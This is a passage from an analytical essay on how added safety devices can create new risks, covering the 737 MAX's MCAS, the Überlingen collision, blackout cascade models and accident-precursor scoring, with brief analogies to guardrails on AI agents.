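Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The safety board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. The guardrail's safety therefore depended on the two crews responding in a way that Boeing had not tested realistically or prepared them for.

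### The redesign

In November 2020, after a grounding of 20 months, the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again with these changes:

- MCAS compares two sensors and switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It can never move the tail so far that pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column.
- The two flight-control computers check each other's results.
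- Every aircraft has a working alert for disagreement between the sensors.
- Pilots receive new checklists and practise the failure in a simulator.

With two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because, as European regulators concluded, the aircraft can still fly and land safely without it.

Automatic intervention can be safe. Since 1988, a newer generation of jets has used computers to stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, a function called flight envelope protection. Airbus reports that fatal losses of control are 91% rarer per flight in this generation than in the previous one, and that this generation has had none in the past decade. Airbus makes most of these aircraft, and they also differ from older jets in other ways, but the record covers more than 293 million flights.

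Most Airbus models compare three angle-of-attack sensors and reject one that disagrees with the other two. But on a Lufthansa A321 in November 2014, two sensors froze at similar angles, and the system rejected the correct one. The stall protection then put the aircraft into a descent, which the pilots stopped by switching off part of the system. This was a common-cause failure, as when two approval checks on an AI agent miss the same dangerous command.

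### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

Two safeguards can also cause an accident by working as designed but contradicting each other. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German investigators' final report (2004) describes how both received help:

1. A Swiss air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend.
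2. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft coordinated an escape. They told the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend.
3. The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed its device, so both aircraft descended.

The two aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board died. If both crews had followed their devices' instructions, the aircraft would have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if neither had carried a device, because the Boeing would have stayed more than 1,000 feet above the collision point.

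Maintenance had disabled the visual alarm that should have warned the controller, and his colleague was resting. The investigators also found that international rules and airline manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether pilots should follow the device or the controller. A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had exposed the same conflict. Regulators have since made clear that pilots must follow the device even when a controller says otherwise, and later software is better at reversing its advice if one aircraft does the opposite of what it advised.

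### Why safety devices can add risk

The sociologist Charles Perrow predicted accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argues that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so fast that nobody has time to intervene. A new safety device adds parts and connections, so it can cause accidents that were impossible before. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

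The MAX fits this account well. One bad sensor set off MCAS and several misleading alarms at once, and the pilots had seconds to work out what connected them. Perrow also warns that people may use a safety device to take more risk, as when ships' captains with radar sailed faster in fog. In the formula, this extra risk-taking is growth in exposure (g), while the reactor's plate is added hazard (a).

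The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and later to the guards who protect nuclear sites. He describes three ways redundancy, the use of several safeguards against the same danger, can backfire. The extra safeguards can cause failures themselves, people can neglect their duties because they expect someone else to catch the problem, and managers can respond to the added protection by taking greater risks.

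A simple calculation shows the first effect. Suppose that in a dangerous situation each of n independent safeguards fails with probability p, and that each also has a small probability q of causing an accident. Then the risk is roughly

pⁿ + n·q

The table uses invented values, with p at 1% and q at 0.001%.

| Safeguards | All fail | One causes an accident | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1.001% |
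| 2 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.0031% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.004% | 0.0040% |

The second safeguard cuts the risk more than eightyfold, but the fourth increases it. The point at which adding safeguards starts to increase the risk depends on q, which builders rarely know.

Aviation also shows signs of neglect. In December 2002, a controller at Guam received an alert that an Airbus was too low and cancelled the alert without telling the crew, as Flight International recounts. The aircraft's own warning sounded, and the aircraft cleared a hill by a few metres. In Pennsylvania in 2003, a first officer mistook the terrain warning for a different alarm, and the crew climbed only when the controller told them to, after coming within an estimated 85 feet of an antenna. In both cases, one safeguard failed partly because of human error, but the other prevented a crash.

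High-reliability researchers study how organisations manage dangerous technology with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, 1987) observed flight operations on US aircraft carriers. Several people monitored the same information, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and learned from small errors. The researchers concluded that redundancy works if an organisation invests in it and people take it seriously. Sagan replies that success so far may partly be luck, and few organisations have as many people or as much practice as a carrier.

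Aviation's overall record favours the high-reliability side. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal jet accidents fell from 0.39 per million flights in 2005 to 0.09 in 2025, while traffic grew by about half. The 2025 figure excludes a Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11. Aircraft gained many protective systems over this period, and any accidents those systems caused were too few to stop the overall rate from falling. The record is still consistent with Perrow's claim that such accidents cannot be eliminated, which does not imply that they must become more common.

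### Accidents prevented and accidents caused

At the Western rate of 1965 to 1974, the 35.2 million jet flights of 2025 would have led to about 42 terrain crashes. Airbus's account of that year describes none. If terrain warnings account for only a tenth of the drop, they prevent about four crashes a year. The 57 fatal terrain crashes that AOPA cites for 1987 to 2005 killed an average of 66 people each, so the warnings would save about 280 lives a year. The two MAX crashes and Überlingen together killed 417 people, fewer than the warnings would save in two years. The share of a tenth is a guess, but even if it were much lower, the warnings would still save more lives than those three accidents took.

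That total does little to reassure someone choosing a single guardrail. The MAX crashed twice in fewer than a million flights before its grounding, a rate of more than two crashes per million. Its generation of jets has averaged 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights over the past decade. On these figures, MCAS added at least 14 times the ordinary risk of a fatal accident, although two crashes give only a rough estimate. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated about 15 more over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The original MCAS is not known to have prevented any crashes.

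Several design features separate the terrain warnings from the original MCAS, and the redesign moved MCAS closer to them.

| Feature | Terrain warning, second version | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | GPS, terrain map and radio altimeter | One sensor | Two sensors |
| Response | Tells the crew to climb | Moves the tail repeatedly | Moves the tail once |
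| Effect of a false reading | Usually an unnecessary climb | Dive unless the crew stops it | Usually switches off |
| Crew's control | Crew decides | Crew can lose control | Crew can always hold the nose up |
| Crew's preparation | Trained to respond | Not told about the function | Trained to handle its failure |

Because crews are free to ignore a terrain warning, they can still fly into the ground, as happened in the crash near Jakarta. Some US fighter jets combine the two approaches in a system that warns the pilot first, takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond and a crash is imminent, and hands control back once the aircraft is climbing away. The equivalent test for an agent's guardrail is what happens when its information is wrong. Holding a deletion for 48 hours by mistake is usually harmless, but a guardrail that mistakenly shuts down servers or reverses payments could start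 the failure it was meant to prevent.

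## Power grids, where preventing small blackouts can bring larger ones

Terrain warnings did not lead pilots to fly closer to mountains, but power grid operators can respond to better protection by sending more power through the same lines. Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson have argued that protecting against small blackouts can therefore make large ones more frequent. If they are right, a guardrail could work as intended and still raise the risk of catastrophe.

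### How common large blackouts are

US utilities have to report blackouts that cut off at least 300 megawatts (MW) of demand or 50,000 customers. One megawatt supplies about 300 customers on average. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed the reports from 1984 to 2006, which also include some smaller events.

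Blackout sizes follow a power law over a wide range, meaning the chance that a blackout exceeds size x is proportional to x^(−α). For the western grid, α is about 1, so blackouts ten times as large are about a tenth as frequent. If sizes followed an exponential distribution instead, every additional 500 MW would divide the frequency by the same factor, and very large blackouts would almost never happen. A bell curve would fall off even faster.

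The table compares the western record, scaled to 1,000 blackouts, with a power law and an exponential curve. Both curves match the record at 1,000 MW, and the exponential also matches it at 500 MW.

| Blackouts larger than | Record | Power law, α = 1 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 441 | 486 | 441 |
| 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| 5,000 MW | 45 | 49 | 2 |
| 10,000 MW | 18 | 24 | 0.005 |

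At about five blackouts a year, the record implies one above 10,000 MW every 11 years, while the exponential curve implies one in about 37,000 years. The last row is based on only two or three events, because the western data contain just 111 blackouts above 100 MW. However, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, tested the pattern on data for the whole continent. After they adjusted for growth in demand and left out the small, unevenly reported events, the power law still fitted far better than the exponential type of curve.

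Because blackout sizes have a power-law tail, large blackouts can carry more total risk than smaller ones even though they are rarer. Carreras and colleagues multiplied probability by cost and estimated that western blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW. Their estimate assumes that larger blackouts also last longer, but Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and duration. If cost rises only in proportion to size, the larger blackouts carry a little under 3 times the risk.

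### A model of a growing grid

Carreras and his co-workers built a simulation called OPA to explain the power law. It follows a grid over many years and has two timescales. On each simulated day:

1. The program sets the demand at every point, with some random variation, and decides how much each power station produces.
2. Each line has a small chance of failing for an outside reason, such as lightning.
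3. When a line fails, its power flows through other lines and may overload them. In *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), which applies OPA to the Balearic Islands, a line counts as overloaded at 90% of its limit.
4. Overloaded lines may fail too. The program redistributes the power after each failure until no more lines fail.
5. If the grid can no longer meet all the demand, the program cuts off some customers. It records a blackout if the unmet share exceeds a small threshold.

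As demand grows over months and years, the lines run closer to their limits. After a blackout, engineers repair every line that failed or was overloaded and raise its capacity slightly. They also add power stations when spare generating capacity runs low, for example when it falls to 20% in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020).

Growth in demand uses up the grid's safety margin, and upgrades after blackouts restore it. Blackouts are rare while the lines have plenty of spare capacity, so there are few upgrades and demand catches up. As the lines become heavily loaded, more frequent blackouts prompt more upgrades. The grid settles close to a critical point, the load at which the risk of a large cascade rises sharply. Physicists call this drift towards a critical point, without anyone aiming for it, self-organised criticality. Near that point, the simulated blackouts follow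 a power law much like that of real blackouts.

### What happened when small failures were suppressed

In *Blackout mitigation assessment in power transmission systems* (2003), Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson added protective measures to this model. One represented operators who can handle a few overloaded lines but not many, so no overloaded line failed until the number of overloads reached a set threshold. Another made each overloaded line less likely to fail, and a third increased spare generating capacity.

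The first measure made small blackouts less frequent but large ones more frequent. Operators prevented the failures that used to prompt upgrades, so demand grew into the remaining capacity. By the time there were more overloads than the operators could handle, many lines were near their limits. The paper also found that mitigation can make blackouts of all sizes rarer without changing the ratio of large to small ones.

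The branching model used earlier for errors between agents shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose 100 lines a year fail for outside reasons, and each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average (m = 0.8), for a total of 500 failures a year. Suppose also that the upgrades after these failures are just enough to keep pace with demand.

A new safeguard now halves the initial failures to 50. At first the total falls to 250, but upgrades also fall. Demand then outgrows the lines, so each failure pushes more of its neighbours over their limits, and m rises until the grid again has 500 failures a year. With 50 initial failures, that means m = 0.9.

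| Lines that fail in one cascade | Before the safeguard | After the grid adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 89 a year | 41 a year |
| More than 10 | 11 a year | 9 a year |
| More than 100 | Once in 7 years | Once in 14 months |
| More than 500 | Once in 600,000 years | Once in 58 years |

The numbers are invented, and the last row is extreme because the calculation assumes failures spread evenly. If they spread as unevenly as in the earlier example where a few errors cause most of the others, cascades above 500 become only about 2.5 times as frequent.

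The delay may be the more practical lesson. In the first year, before demand has caught up, the safeguard halves the number of cascades of every size, so anyone who evaluated it then would judge it a complete success. Carreras and colleagues likewise warn that measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely "sometimes after a delay".

### Robust yet fragile designs

In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed another explanation for power laws, which they call highly optimised tolerance. Their best-known example is a forest whose owner wants as much timber as possible. Firebreaks take up land, so the owner puts most of them where sparks are common, which keeps fires there small. Where sparks are rare, the trees stand in large unbroken blocks, and an unusual spark can burn an enormous area.

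A simplified version of their mathematics shows why this happens even with a perfect design. Let pᵢ be the probability of a fire in region i, and rᵢ the firebreaks there. If the loss from a fire is 1/rᵢ, the owner minimises

expected loss = Σ pᵢ / rᵢ, with the total Σ rᵢ fixed

The solution makes rᵢ proportional to √pᵢ. A region where fires are 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the firebreaks, so a fire there does ten times the damage. The design is robust to the fires its owner expected but fragile to rare ones and to any change in where sparks fall.

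In OPA, the danger arises unplanned as use grows, but in Carlson and Doyle's theory it comes from deliberate planning. Their theory requires neither growth in use nor a grid or forest near a critical point.

The theories also differ on what an added safeguard does. If Carlson and Doyle's forest owner gets more firebreaks and divides them in the same way, fires shrink everywhere. The worst fire gets larger only if the owner moves firebreaks from regions that rarely burn to regions that burn more often. A company would be doing the same if it cut spending on backups to pay for guardrails against its agents' common mistakes, even if the agents did no additional work.

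### Doubts about the model

OPA greatly simplifies the physics by using an approximation called DC power flow, which calculates how much power each line carries but ignores voltage. It also leaves out most of what happens in a control room, such as faulty alarms and misread screens.

The mitigation result depends even more on the upgrade rule. OPA strengthens lines only after a blackout, but real planners also study forecasts and measured loads. If they build new lines as soon as existing ones become heavily loaded, preventing small blackouts doesn't remove their reason to build. The perverse effect should therefore be weaker in a well-planned grid, and could disappear.

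Researchers also disagree about whether real grids sit near a critical point. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, found that long gaps between North American blackouts were more common than a constant random rate would produce, and questioned self-organised criticality as an explanation. Carreras and colleagues answer that the gaps fit random triggers whose rate changes slowly, and that the timing of triggers has no bearing on whether the grid is near a critical point. This rebuts the objection but isn't evidence for self-organised criticality. A power law isn't proof of it either, because Carlson and Doyle's theory also produces one.

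If upgrades after one blackout affect later blackouts, the sizes of blackouts should be correlated over time. Carreras and colleagues tested for this using the Hurst exponent, a statistic that is 0.5 for a series without such correlation and higher if large blackouts tend to cluster over long periods. For the amount of power lost, it was 0.60 in the eastern grid, which mildly supports the idea, and 0.46 in the western grid, which does not support it.

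Only some measures against small blackouts bring larger ones. Carreras and colleagues write that others reduce large blackouts too. They conclude that engineers should judge a measure by its effect on blackouts of all sizes together.

### The blackout of August 2003 and the rules that followed

According to Dobson, Carreras and Newman, a cascade on August 14, 2003 disconnected 61,800 MW in an area of the northeastern United States and Canada with 50 million people. In its 2004 final report, the joint US–Canadian task force traced the start to Ohio, where the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working without the operators noticing. The backup computer took over the same stalled program and also failed, making this a common-cause failure.

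During the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines, each carrying less than its rated load, sagged into trees that the utility had not cut back. Their power moved to other lines. These lines had protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when they detect a short circuit. Shortly after 4 pm, a relay disconnected one of the lines because it had incorrectly registered heavy load and low voltage as a distant short circuit. The blackout then spread across eight states and Ontario within minutes.

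As in OPA, each failure shifted load to other lines. But the first failures had an ordinary cause, and trimming the trees would probably have prevented the whole event, which supports taking simple precautions. The relay is evidence that safeguards can also make things worse, because it spread the failure.

After the 1965 blackout, the industry set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to improve reliability, according to *Cascading Failure Mitigation via Transmission Switching* (2018). Yet Hines and colleagues calculate that the 2003 blackout affected 17% of the US population, compared with 15% in 1965. They also found that large blackouts became no rarer between 1984 and 2006, even after adjusting for growing demand and excluding extreme natural events. OPA would predict this, but other possible explanations are that the precautions were too weak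 or that something else offset them.

NERC's rules were mostly voluntary until 2007, when they became mandatory in the United States. The new standards require utilities to keep trees away from major lines, which prevents initial failures, and to set relays so that heavy load alone doesn't trip them, which limits how far failures spread. The standards therefore don't rely only on preventing small failures.

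It will take a long time to tell whether the rules prevent the largest blackouts. The 1965 and 2003 blackouts were 38 years apart. At that rate, the chance of going 20 years without another would be e^(−20/38), or about 59%, even if the rules did nothing.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on April 28, 2025. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, the entire national load in both countries, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. A panel of 49 experts found no single cause in the official investigation, published by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026).

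This cascade began with excess voltage, which had never before caused a major European blackout. A long high-voltage line that carries little power tends to push the voltage up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how the voltage got out of control:

1. Late that morning, power flows and voltages began to oscillate. French and Spanish operators followed their agreed procedure and damped the oscillations, but this left some lines carrying less power, so the voltage rose.
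2. Shunt reactors, devices that pull the voltage down, could have helped. Operators had switched some of them off when the voltage was low during the oscillations. The reactors needed manual switching, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.
3. Spain lets its 400-kilovolt lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little room before generators disconnect to protect themselves.
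4. Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, generators producing about 2,000 MW disconnected in three steps. Many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and more generators disconnected.
5. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but they could not stop an excess of voltage. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

The disconnection contained the failure. People in the rest of Europe noticed no disturbance, except in a small area of southern France that briefly lost power.

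OPA could not have produced the Iberian blackout, because its cascades start with overloaded lines and it does not model voltage, whereas the Iberian lines were too lightly loaded. Carlson and Doyle's theory describes the blackout better. Cutting off customers is a good defence against a shortage of power, the familiar danger, but it reduces the load on the lines further and so does nothing about excess voltage. Each generator's protection also protected that generator while making things worse for all the others. The panel recommends wider voltage margins, faster voltage control and better monitoring of oscillations.

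Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel found a "perfect storm of multiple factors". Nine years before the blackout, Carreras and colleagues objected to the press calling large blackouts a "perfect storm". Any particular combination of faults is unlikely, but blackout sizes have a power-law tail, so some combination will cause a very large blackout from time to time.

### When added safety turns into heavier use

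The mitigation result applies to another technology only if its operators run the system harder when failures become less frequent, and running it harder makes each fault spread further. The exposure term g in the formula from the first section does not capture this effect, because it multiplies every kind of risk equally. In a grid, heavier use changes the balance between small and large failures, so small ones can keep falling while large ones increase.

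In the invented grid above, halving the initial failures would halve the number of cascades above 500 lines if m stayed at 0.8. A rise in m to only about 0.805 would cancel this benefit, although there would still be far fewer small cascades.

The condition doesn't hold everywhere. An airline gains nothing by flying closer to the ground, and a grid operator that must keep a fixed margin can't reduce it after a good record. It's unclear whether the condition holds for AI agents. Users of coding agents seem to delegate more when approval gets easier, but delegating more work of the same kind doesn't necessarily help faults spread. A closer parallel would be a company that connects its agents to one another, or to live systems it used to keep separate, because nothing has gone wrong for a year.

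Counting incidents would not reveal such a change in time. Carreras and colleagues calculate that in the western grid, the average blackout size in a single year falls within 500 MW of the true average only 15% of the time. They recommend measuring the initial failures and their average spread separately. A large utility can estimate the spread from one year of records, so it could detect a rise in m without waiting for a large blackout.

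## Small accidents and disasters in workplaces and nuclear plants

Unlike large utilities, most employers can't measure how failures spread, so they count small accidents and assume that fewer of them will mean fewer deaths. A company whose AI agents delete fewer files by mistake may similarly conclude that a catastrophe has become less likely. Safety researchers have argued about this inference for decades.

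### Heinrich's triangle and its two meanings

In a 1931 book, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company in the United States, claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

The injury counts behind the ratio may have been calculated from the ratio itself. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that the data covered 550,000 accidents, including 1,666 major injuries and deaths and 48,334 minor injuries. These two counts add up to exactly 50,000, and dividing 50,000 in the ratio 1 to 29 gives the same figures to within one. Nobody can check, because the original data are not available. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) points out that it isn't even clear whether the data came from one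 company or a whole industry.

Some people use the triangle to claim that the ratio of minor to major accidents is fixed, so halving the minor ones would halve the major ones. It is also used to claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes. A steady ratio doesn't show that the causes are the same, as an invented factory illustrates.

| Cause | Injuries a year | Chance that an injury is fatal | Deaths a year |
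|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting and carrying | 80 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.008 |
| Vehicles | 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |

This factory has about one death for every 480 injuries, and on average that ratio will stay the same as long as the work doesn't change. But halving lifting injuries would cut total injuries by 40% and deaths by only 2%. Halving vehicle injuries instead would cut total injuries by 10% and deaths by 48%. In the first section's formula, a guardrail against lifting injuries has a coverage (c) of about 4%, and one against vehicle injuries about 96%.

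### What injuries in mines predicted

US mines have to report accidents to a federal agency, which makes them a good place to test the triangle. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used data on 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser accidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. The data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

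The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death in the following year. The last column adjusts for the hours worked at the mine and for the other types of event.

| Event in the previous year | Number of events | Odds multiplied by | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
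| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of event predicted deaths when considered alone. This was largely because bigger mines, where people work more hours, have more accidents of every kind. Adjusting for hours may also remove some of the real effect, so Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds. They also equate one disabling injury with about 83 near misses, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But effects multiply in this kind of model, so about 25 near misses would have the same effect as one disabling injury (1.08^25 ≈ 6.8).

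The adjustment doesn't account for the type of mine. The sample includes coal mines, stone quarries, and sand and gravel pits. Roof falls, which make up 73% of the near misses, are a danger of underground work, and underground mines may be more dangerous in other ways. If so, a near miss could indicate a dangerous type of mine without sharing a cause with the deaths there.

The causes that Moore and colleagues list give some support to this suspicion.

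| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | 0.2% at most |
| Slips and falls | 9.8% | 24.7% | 0.2% at most |
| Roof falls | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | 1.3% at most | 33.7% | 0.2% at most |

A guardrail that prevented every injury from handling materials would eliminate a third of the injuries that lead to lost or restricted workdays, but at most 1.3% of the deaths. Haulage is the leading cause of death, yet it hardly appears among the near misses, partly because the reporting rules list events such as roof falls, fires and hoist failures, but not a truck narrowly missing someone.

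Counting less serious accidents can therefore help a company or regulator find the mines where a death is most likely, but this doesn't show that preventing those accidents would prevent the deaths. The study is also uninformative about disasters, because it records only whether a mine had a death in a given year. The 2010 Upper Big Branch mine disaster, which killed 29 people, counts the same as an accident that killed one.

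### Injuries that could have been fatal

Krause (2012), in *Safety leadership*, describes two workers with identical minor cuts. One had brushed against a desk, and the other had slipped and nearly fallen from the top of a railcar. Each cut counts as one minor injury, but if the events happened again, only the second worker would be in serious danger.

Krause's consulting firm, BST, worked with a group of companies to find out how many injuries resemble the second cut. Krause reports in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (2010) that about 80% of the less serious injuries had little potential to be serious, and that serious injuries often had different causes. Slides from DEKRA Insight (2016), the consultancy group that BST later joined, put the share with serious potential at 21%. An incident has this potential if changing one thing could have made it life-threatening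 or life-altering, according to The Safety Mag's article on DEKRA's research, *1 in 5 incidents has potential to be serious or fatal*. The 21% could therefore have been serious, but not necessarily fatal.

If these figures are right, a company could prevent four fifths of its injuries without preventing any that might have killed or disabled someone. But both figures come from the same consultancy business, which sells safety advice, and they depend on reviewers' judgments of what might have happened. Independent data at least support the claim that fatal and less serious accidents have different causes. *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* found that transport was involved in 40.3% of deaths but only 8.7% of injuries that caused temporary disability.

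If small and severe accidents had the same causes, their rates should also fall together over time. In several records they haven't:

- **United States:** CII, a research institute for the construction industry, reports that recordable injury rates have improved greatly over a few decades, while the death rate appears to have levelled off.
- **Ontario:** IWH's *Rates of work injuries have declined in Ontario, except the most severe* covers 2004 to 2017. Less severe injuries became rarer, but very severe ones did not become rarer among men and rose by 18% among women.

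IWH, a Canadian research institute, counted an injury as very severe if it cost the province's compensation system more than $3,000. An injury can pass that threshold and still be much less serious than a death, and if the institute did not adjust the threshold for rising costs, more injuries would pass it each year. Reporting can also distort such comparisons, since an employer can hide a sprained wrist much more easily than a death. The trends fit the view that employers have mainly prevented injuries that were never likely to kill, but they don't prove it.

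### Airlines with more incidents had fewer deaths

Airlines report many incidents that harm nobody, and passengers might expect an airline with more of them to be more dangerous. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured an airline's risk as the probability that a passenger who picks one of its flights at random dies on it:

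Q = V / N

N is the number of flights, and V is the share of passengers killed in each accident, summed over all accidents. A crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to V, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2.

Barnett and Wang compared this risk with the rate of non-fatal events at major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

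| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents | −0.34 |

Passengers had a slightly lower risk of death on airlines with more non-fatal events, and the pattern was strongest when those events were serious accidents. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major domestic airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

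These results are weaker evidence against shared causes than they seem, because fatal accidents were so rare. The large US airlines that Barnett and Wang studied over a similar period, 1987 to 1996, had only 15 accidents in which passengers died in 44.7 million flights. The researchers could not rule out that the airlines were equally safe and some were unlucky. If the airlines' true risks hardly differed, incident counts could not have predicted which would have the next crash. The rise in reported incidents may also partly reflect more thorough reporting.

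Larger differences appeared between regions. Airlines from rich democracies had a death risk of about 1 in 8 million on domestic flights, but 1 in 600,000 on routes to the developing world, the same as airlines from developing countries on those routes. Both estimates for those routes are based on the equivalent of only four or five total losses each, but they suggest that a route's hazards can matter more than which airline flies it. In the replayed agent accidents, differences between set-ups were likewise much larger than differences between models.

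### Scoring a near miss by what could have followed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a better method than counting events. Through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, it estimates how likely each event was to end in core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment that failed. If a safety device was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

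An event tree sets out the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling. In this simplified example with invented numbers, three barriers protect the fuel:

1. Emergency diesel generators supply power. They fail once in 1,000 times.
2. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the fuel. It fails once in 100 times.
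3. If the pump fails too, the crew can try to restore power before the fuel overheats. They fail once in 10 times.

| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Crew restores power in time | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.999 |
| Fail | Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.00099 |
| Fail | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.000009 |
| Fail | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.000001 |

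If the storm cuts the power and the diesel generators start, the event scores 1 in a million, which includes the chance that the generators could have failed. If they do fail and the pump keeps the fuel cool, the first barrier has failed and the score is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. The fuel is undamaged in both cases, so the two events would look the same in a record of outcomes.

An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster contributes as much risk as a thousand events with a 1 in a million chance each. If the industry had a thousand of these minor events and one serious one, preventing half of the minor events would cut the number of events by about 50% but the risk by only 25%. Preventing the serious one would cut the number of events by 0.1% and the risk by half.

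The NRC calls an event a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, although the threshold for disturbances such as a loss of power is higher at some plants. A score of 1 in 10,000 makes it an important precursor and 1 in 1,000 a significant one. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes how analysts applied the method:

- In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down, and its emergency generators started. The event scored 4 in a million.
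- The failure of an emergency generator at the Sequoyah plant in 2023 scored 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.
- In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar closed the wrong valve and disabled one of two cooling systems while the other was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and inspectors rated the mistake as having very low safety significance.

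US nuclear plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two contributed about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72, so counting precursors alone would have missed where most of the risk came from.

Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend over the decade as a sign that the industry's risk management works. The total risk also showed no significant trend, but two events made up most of it, so a real change could easily go unnoticed. The method gets more information out of near misses, but some uncertainty remains because few of them are serious.

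The scores also depend on the analysts' model of the plant. The event tree above multiplies the three probabilities as if the barriers failed independently. If one power loss in 10,000 comes with a flood that defeats all three barriers, core damage is about 100 times as likely as the tree implies. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators. Common-cause failures like this also undermine layers of checks on an AI agent.

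A company could score its agents' near misses in the same way if it records which barriers failed and which remained in each incident. A deletion that a 48-hour delay makes reversible would score low. The PocketOS deletion would score much higher, because the only recent copy was a backup that the customer, and apparently some of the host's staff, didn't know they could rely on.

### Nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island

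In March 1979, part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The industry responded with full-scale control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and risk studies of each plant. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) examined how the frequency and cost of accidents changed afterwards.

One dataset covers 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and expresses their harm in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. The rate of accidents that cost more than $20 million fell from the 1970s onward, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 a year per reactor, or about one a year worldwide.

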